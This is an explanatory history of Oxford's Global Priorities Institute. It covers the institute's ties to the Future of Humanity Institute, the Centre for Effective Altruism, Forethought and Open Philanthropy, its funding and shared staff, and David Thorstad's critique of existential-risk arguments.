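# The Global Priorities Institute's ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, Forethought and effective altruism

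## How GPI grew out of Oxford's effective altruism organisations

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), part of the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, studied how to do the most good with limited resources. It opened in 2018 and closed in July 2025. GPI grew out of effective altruism, a movement and body of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Effective altruists compare charities by what they achieve per pound, choose careers by how much good they could do, and debate which of the world's problems matter most. The movement now attracts wide attention and some hostility. AFP reported accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

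The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill founded GPI. Its field was global priorities research, the academic study of which problems and interventions most deserve scarce resources. Much of its work concerned longtermism, roughly the view that the best opportunities to do good lie in influencing the very far future. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) put longtermism first among its topics. The 2020 version began from the point that nobody has the resources to solve every problem, so anyone who wants to improve the world as much as possible has to choose.

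*Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017), a podcast interview from the months when Hutchinson was setting GPI up, discussed whether it is better to save a child from malaria today or to avert a pandemic some centuries from now. Counting the lives on each side does not settle even this seemingly simple choice, because the long-run effect of saving the child on population is uncertain. The child may have children and grandchildren, making the population larger ever after. But if the child had died, the parents might have had another, in which case saving the child hardly changes the long-run numbers.

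### The organisations and their names

GPI grew out of two older Oxford organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). FHI, which Nick Bostrom led in the same faculty as GPI from 2005 to 2024, studied large questions about humanity's prospects, especially the risks that could end them. CEA runs the effective altruism movement's conferences, groups and online forum. GPI did academic research and, according to the history it left on its website, tried to get other academics to work on the same questions.

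As Kaufman explained in *CEA Disambiguation* (2022), Oxford's effective altruists had two main organisations in 2011: Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. They created the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) as a legal body to hold both. The charity then took on conferences, local groups and the forum, and people came to use "CEA" both for the team that ran these and for the whole charity.

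In 2022 the charity was renamed the Effective Ventures Foundation, while the team inside it kept the old name, Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* lists a name-change certificate dated 25 August. Kaufman put the change in September, when Giving What We Can's *Announcement* (2022) told donors about it and cited the growing number of projects under the charity. CEA was still a project of Effective Ventures in early 2026, and its *Building sustainable momentum* set early to mid-2026 as the target for leaving. The CEA that helped to start GPI in 2016 and 2017 is therefore, legally, the charity now called Effective Ventures.

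### The Global Priorities Project

FHI and CEA had worked together on priorities before GPI existed. Their Global Priorities Project began in January 2014 with three-quarters of the time of one researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, and occasional hours from others at the two organisations. It stayed small, and in its account of 2015 it put the total effort so far at about 34 months of one person's full-time work, a little over a third of it on policy and the rest on methods for setting priorities.

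*Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* (Grace, 2014) describes the work on methods, with the example of how much money should go into nuclear fusion. People have some idea how valuable success would be but very little idea how hard the problem is, yet every budget implies a guess about the odds of success. Cotton-Barratt wanted to make that guess explicit so that others could dispute it.

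The Global Priorities Project's policy work reached further than its staffing would suggest. Its report on unprecedented technological risks circulated within the British government, and two of the report's authors were invited to write a chapter for the Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report. The project also sent officials criticisms of the method behind Britain's national risk assessment. It understood that they had made some of the changes, though it acknowledged that others had asked for some of them too. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) had four authors from the project and one from FHI. Finland's foreign ministry then paid for the project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which narrowed more than 100 proposals to three: rules for geoengineering research, international plans for engineered pandemics, and more diplomatic attention to existential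 risks.

GPI took up little of the project's policy work, but it shared the idea of making the study of priorities academically respectable. In March 2014 Cotton-Barratt told Grace that this might be valuable because the conclusions would carry more weight and the field could draw on people who want to work at universities. He thought academics neglected the subject partly because other topics were better for their careers. He added that economists had done a great deal of relevant work but tended not to turn it into a ranking of causes. GPI's pairing of philosophy with economics fits his account well.

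Some research questions carried over too. Cotton-Barratt had contributed to a book chapter on valuing health and consumption together. In 2017 Hutchinson suggested a broader measure, also covering education and economic advancement, as a possible project for GPI, and cited him as one of the few people who had tried to develop such a measure.

### From CEA's payroll to the university

In *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (July 2016), MacAskill announced that he would run CEA himself and that the Global Priorities Project would merge into it. CEA also planned an academic institute at Oxford, under a working name the founders later dropped. Greaves would direct its research, and Michelle Hutchinson, who was running Giving What We Can and had an Oxford doctorate in applied ethics, would direct operations. MacAskill hoped to open it in October 2017 if the grant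 applications succeeded.

CEA housed the project while it looked for funding, and paid its first two employees, Hutchinson and Jon Courtney. By the time of the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, February 2017* (2017), the project had received a first small grant and CEA was moving the institute fully into the university. The same reorganisation broke up what remained of the Global Priorities Project. Its policy work moved across the hall to FHI, along with Sebastian Farquhar, who had led it. A small theoretical team stayed at CEA and expected to work closely with both institutes.

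In December 2017, Hutchinson told Wiblin and colleagues, Oxford still did not recognise GPI as distinct from FHI, which formally employed people like Greaves. This slowed recruitment even when GPI had a candidate and the money. Greaves was director, MacAskill was a researcher, and a third philosopher, Andreas Mogensen, was due to join in January. A couple of economists came to workshops as research associates. Hiring economists was difficult because Oxford requires an institute to belong to a faculty, GPI belonged to philosophy, and economists wanted posts in their own department.

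EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* dates the institute's establishment to January 2018. The University of Oxford announced the opening on 6 April in *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), where it thanked the funders, Open Philanthropy and two private donors. In a fuller notice, *New Global Priorities Institute opens*, the university promised close work with the Department of Economics. Although GPI was separate from FHI on paper, in May the university was still telling visitors to buzz for FHI when they came to seminars that Greaves and Hutchinson helped to organise.

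FHI's role seems to have been mostly administrative. A new institute needs an existing unit to issue its contracts, and FHI was the obvious choice. CEA was more involved, since it had announced the plan, provided its chief executive as a co-founder and paid the first salaries.

### The case for an academic wing

Hutchinson said GPI was meant to be at least the beginnings of the movement's academic wing. Many of the movement's founders were academics, but she told Wiblin and colleagues that they had mostly done their effective altruist work outside their academic time, and that academia and effective altruism had stayed separate. When GPI advertised for someone to cover her post for six months, it asked for a person who "cares deeply about effective altruism".

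Hutchinson's most practical argument was about recruitment. Someone who leaves academia will find it very hard to get a top professorship later, so some strong researchers would join only if the job was at a university. GPI had already met such people. Even at a university, working on GPI's topics could hurt a researcher's career, because the best journals might not want the papers. GPI therefore planned to ask researchers to spend half their time on a shared agenda and leave them the other half for work that would impress their discipline. Hutchinson gave no numbers and was raising money at the time, but she was describing her own hiring, and the incentive is easy to believe.

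She also expected academic criticism to improve the ideas. Effective altruists usually count every consequence of an action, including the indirect ones. Medical ethics mostly forbids doctors from doing so. It would be grossly unfair, for example, to favour a patient who is a social worker over one who is a corporate tax lawyer because society needs her more. Someone should investigate whether there is a good reason for that rule, because if there is, the movement may be weighing consequences wrongly.

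Greaves was meanwhile working on the objection that effective altruism looks only at individuals and so misses what people can achieve together. Her example was a supermarket that reorders chickens in batches of 50. A shopper who decides not to buy a chicken will most likely change nothing, but there is a one-in-50 chance that the purchase would have triggered the next order. The expected reduction is therefore 1/50 × 50, or one chicken. The same reasoning applies to joining a protest. On this view, an individual can take account of collective action without treating the group as the decision-maker.

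These benefits came with delays and expense. People in the movement often want an answer before the next round of donations, but academic papers take years. Oxford would not let GPI hire anyone until it had the money for the whole contract, and a permanent post needed an endowment of around £5 million. Overheads could add between 50% and nearly 100% to the cost of a salary. Some donors thought that less academic groups would produce usable research faster, but backed GPI because they wanted academics to engage with the questions and wanted the movement's existing beliefs written up persuasively.

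Hutchinson also drew on the history of cryonics, the freezing of the newly dead in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, which means building objects molecule by molecule. Both won early press coverage and then failed to grow much. She suggested this was partly because cryobiologists and chemists shut them out. The enthusiasts had been dismissive of these scientists and had attracted publicity before much of the science existed. Effective altruists had also done quick, somewhat shallow work and received a lot of attention for it. They could easily annoy the people who had spent decades on tools that effective altruists used all the time, such as the disability-adjusted life year, a standard measure of disease burden.

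She allowed that the two movements may have stalled for many reasons. Scientists may have kept their distance because they thought the claims were wrong, rather than because the movements were rude. If that was the main trouble, effective altruism has little to learn from it, since its central claims are about values and cost-effectiveness and do not depend on a technology that may never work, such as reviving frozen bodies. If the trouble was rudeness, a charity can fix it without an institute of its own, by reading academics, crediting them and inviting them in.

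Hutchinson saw neoliberalism, the free-market school of economics, as a hopeful precedent. It had a poor reputation in the 1940s and 1950s but was dominant by the 1970s. She thought this was at least partly due to a concerted effort to build up its ideas in universities. Academics test ideas, advise governments and journalists, and teach future leaders. The comparison came up in the interview through a blog post by a CEA staff member, and Hutchinson offered it as her impression.

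The free-market precedent is weak evidence. High inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s also badly damaged the rival school, and free-market economists had think tanks and business donors as well as professorships. The interview also gives no examples of movements that gained a foothold in universities and went no further. Even taken at face value, the precedent implies a wait of two or three decades, and GPI lasted seven and a half years.

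The arguments about recruitment and criticism are the stronger part of the case, and they do not depend on the history. Hutchinson proposed to judge GPI chiefly by its articles in top journals. It did well by that standard, since the staff publications it lists include papers in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*.

### GPI from 2018 to 2025

- **January 2018:** GPI began as an institute in its own right, with Greaves as director. In the same year MacAskill founded the Forethought Foundation, which, according to EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*, worked closely with it.
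- **January 2019:** GPI announced a predoctoral programme in economics, whose alumni later went on to universities including Stanford, Chicago and MIT.
- **February 2019:** Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues published a new research agenda.
- **April 2023:** Eva Vivalt, an economist, set out her plans as incoming director. The EA Forum still listed her as director in May 2025.
- **November 2024:** GPI released its last set of research agendas. By the end it had one each for philosophy, economics and psychology.
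- **End of July 2025:** GPI closed, having held 20 academic workshops.

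## Shared buildings and shared money

### From Littlegate House to Trajan House

GPI spent its first years in Littlegate House, Oxford, where FHI was also based, and both institutes moved to Trajan House in the year to June 2021. According to *Trajan House*, an undated notice from the University of Oxford's estates office, the university leased about half of the new building for them and CEA leased the other half. CEA here means the whole charity that became Effective Ventures in 2022. The charity also housed the Forethought Foundation, MacAskill's grant-making and research project.

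The university said the move would give FHI and GPI the room they needed to expand and let them collaborate more closely. Read strictly, this refers to collaboration between FHI and GPI, not with CEA. But Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruist organisations, gave the university and CEA two grants totalling $776,271 for what it described as a single new office, which CEA would share with the Forethought Foundation, FHI and GPI.

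The building has a large cafeteria that serves lunch every day, so a GPI philosopher could easily get to know the people who ran the movement's conferences. News, drafts and job openings probably spread quickly. But sharing a building does not establish who influenced whom, or whether GPI's researchers found their neighbours persuasive.

Effective Ventures ran the building until August 2025, when CEA took over. By then FHI and GPI had closed, and two other tenants, the statistics publisher Our World in Data and the AI policy group GovAI, had left. In 2026 the main occupants are CEA and Forethought, the research organisation that grew out of the Forethought Foundation. People from 80,000 Hours, the donor advisers Longview, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and several other groups also have desks there.

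### What the move cost

Although GPI and FHI belonged to the university, the charity next door held some of their money. It kept a restricted fund for each institute, which it could spend only on the purpose the donors had named. It used these funds to pay the institutes' share of the rent and running costs.

The balances on 30 June each year, from the notes to the charity's accounts, were:

| Year | GPI fund | FHI fund |
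|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £495,547 | £2,373,900 |
| 2021 | −£408,685 | −£106,080 |
| 2022 | −£963,622 | −£650,257 |
| 2023 | £50,199 | £249,403 |
| 2024 | £760,174 | nil |
| 2025 | £268,159 | no fund |

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2021* (2021) attributed the first deficits to higher-than-expected moving and refurbishment costs. GPI's fund spent £182,340 that year, and the charity moved another £721,892 out of it into general funds. It also moved £2,230,484 out of FHI's fund. The charity spent £1.9 million on improvements to leased property that year, so most of the transferred money probably went on fitting out the new offices.

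The charity expected a "major donor" to cover both deficits within a year, but this did not happen in time. The deficits grew because both institutes kept incurring rent and running costs, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022*. GPI's fund spent £554,937 and received no income.

Because the fund was in deficit, Effective Ventures was paying GPI's bills before the money for them had arrived. In effect, the charity was lending GPI almost £1 million by the summer of 2022. This is a closer tie than sharing a building, since tenants do not normally pay each other's bills. The deficit did not make GPI insolvent, because both institutes held further reserves at the university.

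In February 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded GPI £2,065,000 for operational costs and sent the money through Effective Ventures. The comparison figures in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* show that the GPI fund's income for the year to June 2023 was £2,067,189, only £2,189 more than the grant. The fund had started that year £963,622 in debt, so nearly half of the grant went on clearing the deficit. After a £40,000 transfer from elsewhere in the charity and £1,093,369 of spending, the fund ended the year with about £50,000.

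FHI's fund recovered the same year, with income of £1,623,662. Most of this was probably the £1.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave Effective Ventures for FHI's office space.

Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* lists the GPI fund's income in its last full year as minus £487,802. The figure is negative because the charity charged each project for its use of central resources and recorded the charge as a reduction in the project's income. GPI's direct spending from the fund that year was only £4,213.

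### Open Philanthropy's grants to GPI

Open Philanthropy lists six awards to GPI totaling $17,626,434. This total excludes the money for the shared office and for FHI's space. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the grant notices.

| Award | Pounds | Dollars | Term | Passed through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | £2,410,953 | $3,112,969 | Five years | Americans for Oxford |
| April 2020 | — | $3,298,715 | — | University of Oxford |
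| June 2021 | £2,391,333 | $3,333,997 | Four years | University of Oxford |
| August 2022 | £2,005,206 | $2,296,001 | Two years | — |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 | $2,506,291 | — | Effective Ventures |
| October 2023 | £2,395,000 | $3,078,461 | — | Effective Ventures and the University of Oxford |

Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* dates the whole £2,410,953 grant to February 2018. A fuller copy of the notice, Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*, includes an update saying that Open Philanthropy added to the grant in August 2019 and raised the published amount to match, so the original award was smaller. The original award went through Americans for Oxford, a charity that collects American donations for the university, and was meant to pay for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, visitors, seminars and a larger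 office. Open Philanthropy's April 2020 grant was for more research fellows.

Exchange rates also distort the comparison between years. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, valued the August 2022 award at $2,296,001 in its notice *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2022)* and the next award at $2,506,291 in *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2023)*. That is a rise of 9% in dollars but 3% in pounds, the currency in which GPI paid its staff.

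Open Philanthropy's October 2023 award consisted of two grants, but it published only their total, £2,395,000. The GPI fund at Effective Ventures received £932,564 in the year to June 2024, apparently after central charges, so a large part of the award presumably went directly to the university.

Two private donors backed GPI alongside Open Philanthropy when it opened. Open Philanthropy's first award was at most £2.4 million, including a later supplement, so if the seed funding totalled about £4 million, at least £1.6 million came from other sources.

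### Why GPI kept needing new grants

A permanent post needs an endowment large enough for the investment returns to cover a senior salary, pension and overheads indefinitely. Assuming this takes about £5 million, from which the university would draw 3%, or £150,000, a year, seed funding of about £4 million would not have endowed a single post.

The later grants would have made little difference. All six Open Philanthropy awards come to roughly £14 million at the exchange rates of the time, more than enough to endow two posts at that price. GPI instead hired people on fixed-term contracts. It had 15 full-time researchers by late 2021, according to *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*. This was a sensible way to build a field quickly, but GPI could keep its staff only if someone renewed the funding every few years.

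The commitments became larger per year and shorter. The first award averaged £482,000 a year over five years. The next award with a published term, described in Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2021)*, averaged £598,000 a year over four years, and the one in August 2022 averaged about £1 million a year over two. Because GPI had to fund each contract in full beforehand, researchers already in post had some protection if a grant ended, but GPI's ability to replace them was much less protected.

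A reader of GPI's last research agendas used figures from Open Philanthropy's website to ask about GPI's finances. Eva Vivalt, GPI's director, replied that the funding had never been as concentrated as it appeared from those figures. She said that Open Philanthropy was not the only funder, that grants could support work many years ahead, and that the dates on the website did not match the dates when GPI applied for or received money. She accepted that money was tighter than before but denied that this was why GPI had decided to run its fellowship for doctoral students less often. The programme took up a great deal of researchers' time, she said, and most of its value came from the few best participants.

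She was right about the dates, because the 2018, 2021 and 2022 awards all covered part of 2022. A chart of grants by award date would therefore show jumps that GPI's budget never had. Her point about other funders is harder to judge because she gave no amounts. GPI had private donors in 2018, which supports her point, but almost all the income of its fund at Effective Ventures in the year to June 2023 matches a single Open Philanthropy grant. That fund held only part of GPI's money. Open Philanthropy may have supplied a smaller share than its website implies and still have been the one donor GPI could not do without.

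### Did the funder steer the research?

A funder in that position can influence research without giving instructions, because researchers who know that their institute needs another grant in two years may avoid conclusions that would disappoint the people deciding on it. Those people were also close to the movement. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amounts for the 2020 grant and the shared office by pooling its members' judgments. Nick Beckstead investigated the 2018 grant and, according to Open Philanthropy, the 2021 grant. He joined the charity's board in July 2021, the month after the 2021 grant was awarded.

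The order of events counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy directly steered GPI, at least on its largest choice. GPI had settled on longtermism as its first research focus by the end of 2018. Open Philanthropy had made its first grant in February 2018 because it was interested in supporting effective altruism, and it filed the first three grants under "Other Areas". In 2021 it gave a new reason, that it wanted more people doing research on humanity's long-run future. It began filing GPI under global catastrophic risks only in 2022.

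Open Philanthropy's choice of whom to fund explains its agreement with GPI's work better than instructions to researchers would. Greaves and MacAskill already took the far future seriously, and Open Philanthropy backed them knowing this. A funder that chooses people it agrees with will get work it agrees with, without needing to interfere. Its money still influences which institutes exist and how large they grow. Grant notices and rent bills cannot show whether the money changed what GPI's researchers concluded. Evidence of that would have to come from the research itself, for example from a paper that GPI dropped or softened to help get a grant renewed.

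In its 2025 accounts, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) named Open Philanthropy as the one major donor behind most of its funding and said it worked very closely with several of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers. So when the charity covered GPI's deficit while waiting for a grant, both it and GPI were depending on Open Philanthropy.

### How the charity described the relationship

The charity named its affiliates in every annual report. In 2021 it listed GPI and FHI as organisations with a similar mission, with which it shares office space and "collaborates extensively". It used the same phrase in 2022 and in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023).

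In its 2024 accounts, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) dropped the reference to extensive collaboration. It wrote that it "has also been affiliated" with the two institutes and that it shared an office with GPI at the time. A year later, it put the affiliation in the past tense and noted that both institutes had since ceased operations.

This may have reflected changes at FHI and the charity rather than GPI and the movement drifting apart. FHI closed in 2024, so the old sentence was no longer true of both institutes. The charity was also loosening all its ties, as its trustees had decided in November 2023 to turn every project it housed into an independent organisation and eventually wind the charity down.

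The drafting was not very careful either. The 2025 accounts list FHI as an affiliate during the year to June 2025, although it had closed before that year began. In all five reports the charity wrote that it "provides advice and shares knowledge with these organisations", even in the last, where the line comes directly after the news that both had shut. The charity evidently copied much of the passage from one year to the next, so "collaborates extensively" is poor evidence of how much it and GPI worked together in any particular year.

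## Forethought, shared staff and shared ideas

The Forethought Foundation's main mission was to complement GPI. MacAskill announced the foundation on 4 December 2018, according to the EA Forum, and became its director. Laura Pomarius was assistant director. The two research fellows were Aron Vallinder in philosophy and Philip Trammell in economics.

### The division of labour

GPI's programmes brought researchers to Oxford, while the foundation wanted to support academics elsewhere, mostly with money. Master's and doctoral students in philosophy or economics could apply for a fellowship of £5,000 a year, which came with an annual event in Oxford and the chance to apply for full funding of their degree. The foundation also planned to offer larger research grants and to help GPI directly by improving visitors' stays, saving staff time and advising on strategy. It was willing to fund critics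 as well as defenders of longtermism.

The foundation hoped to raise £1.5 million for 2019 and 2020 and had £450,000 of that at launch. It budgeted £300,000 for staff, £170,000 for the office, travel and similar costs, and between £650,000 and £1 million for fellowships, scholarships and small grants. It left the larger research grants out of the budget because it expected to recommend them directly to major donors. Open Philanthropy also gave it £278,488.

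Splitting the work this way was sensible, since a charity can probably send £5,000 to a student abroad much more easily than an Oxford institute can. The foundation meant to become a separate charity in 2019, but in 2022 it was still a project of Effective Ventures.

### From a book to artificial intelligence

By then the foundation's work was rather different. The first objective that Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) listed for it for the year to June 2022 was to finish, publish and market *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book about the importance of our actions in the long run. The fellowships continued. The charity reported that the book sold well and spread the messages of effective altruism and longtermism.

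The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists the same book among its staff's publications, because MacAskill worked for both organisations. But GPI did not usually try to win people over. It said in a guide for applicants to its summer programme that it mainly did prioritisation, which helps people who already want to do the most good, rather than advocacy, which increases the number of such people. In 2018 GPI and the foundation divided the work by place, and by 2022 the foundation had also taken on much of the advocacy.

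The next change was larger. In the months before it left Effective Ventures, Forethought was studying how the world should handle the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people. Its main paper of the period, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), discusses the possibility that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It covers new weapons, concentrated power and the treatment of digital minds as well as AI takeover.

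Sources differ on whether the present Forethought is the same organisation as the foundation. According to the EA Forum, the foundation shut down in 2024 and should not be confused with the present Forethought. The EA Forum cites the foundation's LinkedIn page and William MacAskill's website. The website is weak evidence, because its *Nonprofits* page gives the years 2018 to 2024 but does not mention a closure. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) instead treated Forethought as a single project that changed focus over time and became independent on 28 February 2025.

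Forethought's own account shows that the charity was right about the legal project and the forum's wiki about the work. Forethought calls itself a new team and project that began in mid-2024, and says it used the old foundation to get its operations started. When a reader asked whether the foundation had ceased to operate, a team member said that in most relevant senses it had, that the fellowships were over, and that the continuity was mainly legal and administrative. The team kept the old name after considering roughly 500 names and liking none better.

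Forethought did not take over GPI's role. When it launched publicly in March 2025, it named FHI and a research team at Open Philanthropy as its inspirations and did not mention GPI. It planned to publish mostly on its own website and in preprints, for people who think about AI in companies, think tanks and government. Forethought's *About us* describes a non-profit company in Oxford funded by private donations.

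Forethought remains close to effective altruism, however. Longview and Coefficient Giving both recommend it to donors, according to its *2025 Fundraiser*. Forethought also reports that 80,000 Hours named its research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems.

### People with more than one post

Several people held posts in two or more of these organisations, sometimes at the same time. The Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page, archived in June 2022, is the source for the advisory board and Trammell's posts at GPI. The Org's staff directory entry *Max Dalton* is the source for Dalton's earlier jobs.

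| Person | Connection with GPI | Posts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | Co-founder and senior research fellow, 2017–2025; chair of the advisory board in 2022 | Director of the Forethought Foundation, 2018–2024; trustee of Effective Ventures; now at Forethought |
| Philip Trammell | Scholar and research affiliate in 2022 | Research fellow at the Forethought Foundation in 2018 |
| Toby Ord | Co-author | FHI researcher; trustee of Effective Ventures until July 2022 |
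| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Co-author | FHI researcher; trustee of Effective Ventures until February 2023 |
| Nick Beckstead | Co-author | Investigator of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to GPI; trustee of Effective Ventures from July 2021 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Advisory board in 2022 | Research analyst at Open Philanthropy |
| Habiba Islam | Advisory board in 2022 | Adviser at 80,000 Hours |
| Max Dalton | None | Formerly a researcher at FHI and executive director of CEA; now director of Forethought |

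MacAskill's posts overlapped the most. He was a trustee of the charity throughout the year to June 2022, while it was covering GPI's deficit. He therefore had a legal duty to the charity while also working at GPI. He left the board sometime between July 2023 and June 2024.

Beckstead's position was also awkward. In June 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded the second grant to GPI that he had investigated. A month later, GPI released a working paper he had written with Teruji Thomas, one of its philosophers. He was probably writing with a member of GPI's staff while assessing GPI for its largest funder.

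The advisory board looks less worrying. Seven of its ten members other than MacAskill were academics, including the philosophers Onora O'Neill and Peter Singer and the economist Michael Kremer. Muehlhauser's seat gave someone from Open Philanthropy a regular chance to offer opinions, but not the power to run the institute.

### How ideas moved between the organisations

GPI told its summer applicants that a paper could do good by reaching practical decision-makers directly or by getting other academics to work on an important question. Academic prestige is critical for persuading academics, but in itself it is irrelevant if a foundation's staff can read the draft and act on it.

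The movement mattered most for the direct route. In its plans for 2022, the Global Priorities Institute wrote that several of its key routes to impact depended on effective altruists taking up its ideas, and that effective altruists also played an important role in its hiring. It planned talks at effective altruism conferences, podcast appearances and short summaries of its papers. Such readers could use Trammell's finding that philanthropists who care more about the future than other funders do should, in many circumstances, invest all their money for a long time before spending any.

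Ideas also came to GPI from effective altruism, and GPI's researchers did not always accept them. Effective altruists generally prefer neglected problems because they think an extra pound or hour achieves more where few people already work. Jacob Barrett and Loren Fryxell, a philosopher and an economist at GPI, asked whether this holds for political change. A campaign may achieve nothing until it has enough supporters and then succeed all at once. If so, an extra supporter may be worth more to a campaign that is already large.

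Some of GPI's best-known publications had authors from several of the organisations. MacAskill and Ord wrote *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with the philosopher Krister Bykvist, about what to do when you do not know which moral theory is true. They propose, roughly, weighing what each theory recommends by how likely the theory is and how much is at stake according to it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explored a rival method, which treats the theories as parties to a negotiation, but tentatively concluded that it was worse.

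*The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) applies a similar idea to theories of rational choice. Its five authors included MacAskill, Vallinder from the Forethought Foundation and Carl Shulman, an FHI research associate. Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their choice will bring about, while under evidential decision theory they should also consider what their choice indicates about the world, including what similar people will do.

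Suppose an altruist is 90% confident in the causal theory, and a thousand other people reason as she does. On the evidential theory, her choice is evidence of what they will all choose, so about a thousand times as much is at stake. Weighting the stakes by her confidence gives 0.1 × 1,000, or 100, for the evidential theory and 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, for the causal theory. So she should follow the evidential theory even though she thinks it is probably false.

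These papers confirm that people in the organisations read each other's work closely and collaborated. Shared authorship is weaker evidence that the movement determined views at GPI, because philosophers interested in the same unusual questions tend to write together wherever they work. Cases where someone at GPI disagreed with the movement are a better test of its influence.

### David Thorstad's challenge

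David Thorstad was a visiting fellow at GPI in the summer of 2019 and a postdoctoral fellow from July 2020 to August 2023, according to his CV. In *High risk, low reward* (2023) he challenged the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Many who make the claim also think the risk is high, including Ord, who puts it at one in six by 2100.

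Thorstad begins with a simple model from Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything that may follow. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or f × v.

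The gain from a proportional cut in this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20%, a 10% cut brings it down to 18%, which adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, a gain of a tenth of a century's value. If the risk is 2%, the same cut adds only a fifth of a percentage point, but the future is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century's value, which is a lot but not astronomical.

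More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing the risk by less than one might expect. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, the gain from cutting a risk r by a fraction f becomes fv/r. A 10% cut is then worth 0.5v if the risk is 20%, and 50v if it is 0.2%, so the work is worth less when the risk is higher. In a short version for an Oxford ethics blog, Thorstad concluded that people who publicise alarming estimates of the risk may be strengthening their opponents' case.

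### The time of perils

The natural reply is that the risk will not stay high. Humanity may be in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, a period in which it has powerful technology but has not yet learned to control it. If the danger soon passes, surviving this century could lead to an extremely long future.

Thorstad calculated how much this would help. The table shows the gain, in centuries of value, from a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

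| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad considered three reasons to expect this and found none convincing.

One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as a single community rather than as rival nations. But a government that now protects 5% of the world's people would have only 20 times as many to protect if everyone united. Thorstad thought the argument needed a far larger change.

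Leopold Aschenbrenner, a research affiliate of GPI, gave another reason. In his economic model, people who grow richer gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad objected that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a device that steers asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it.

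The last is that settling other planets would protect humanity from a disaster on any one planet. This would help with asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad doubted that a Mars colony would stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth.

He left out a fourth reason, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. He said the question was too difficult to address in one paper. This is a serious gap, because AI is the reason some people expect the danger to pass.

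Thorstad had already posted the argument on the movement's forum as *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). One reader thought it strange to assume a constant risk even after the dangerous period, since a richer civilisation would spend more on staying alive. Thorstad answered that for humanity to have any chance of surviving for ever, the risk generally has to keep falling quickly, and he wanted critics to explain what would make it do so. Another reader noted that the risk was low for most of history, so if it is high now, a return to low risk is not obviously less likely than high risk for ever.

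*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a better objection, which is that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that the risk will never fall close to zero. The table supports this, since even a 1% chance of the most favourable case adds 1.6 centuries of expected value, 16 times the gain in the simple model. A small chance of a time of perils is therefore enough for the objection to work. Thorstad's paper gives good reasons to doubt that the danger will pass soon, but they don't justify near-certainty that it won't.

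### Dissent and its limits

GPI released the paper as a working paper and posted it on the EA Forum in July 2023. Riley Harris's *Summary* explained it to general readers on GPI's website. When Thorstad left for Vanderbilt University that August, GPI kept him on as a senior research associate. He later edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Barrett. GPI also publicised his criticism of the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. Its researchers could evidently criticise views held by many of its funders and neighbours without losing their ties to the institute.

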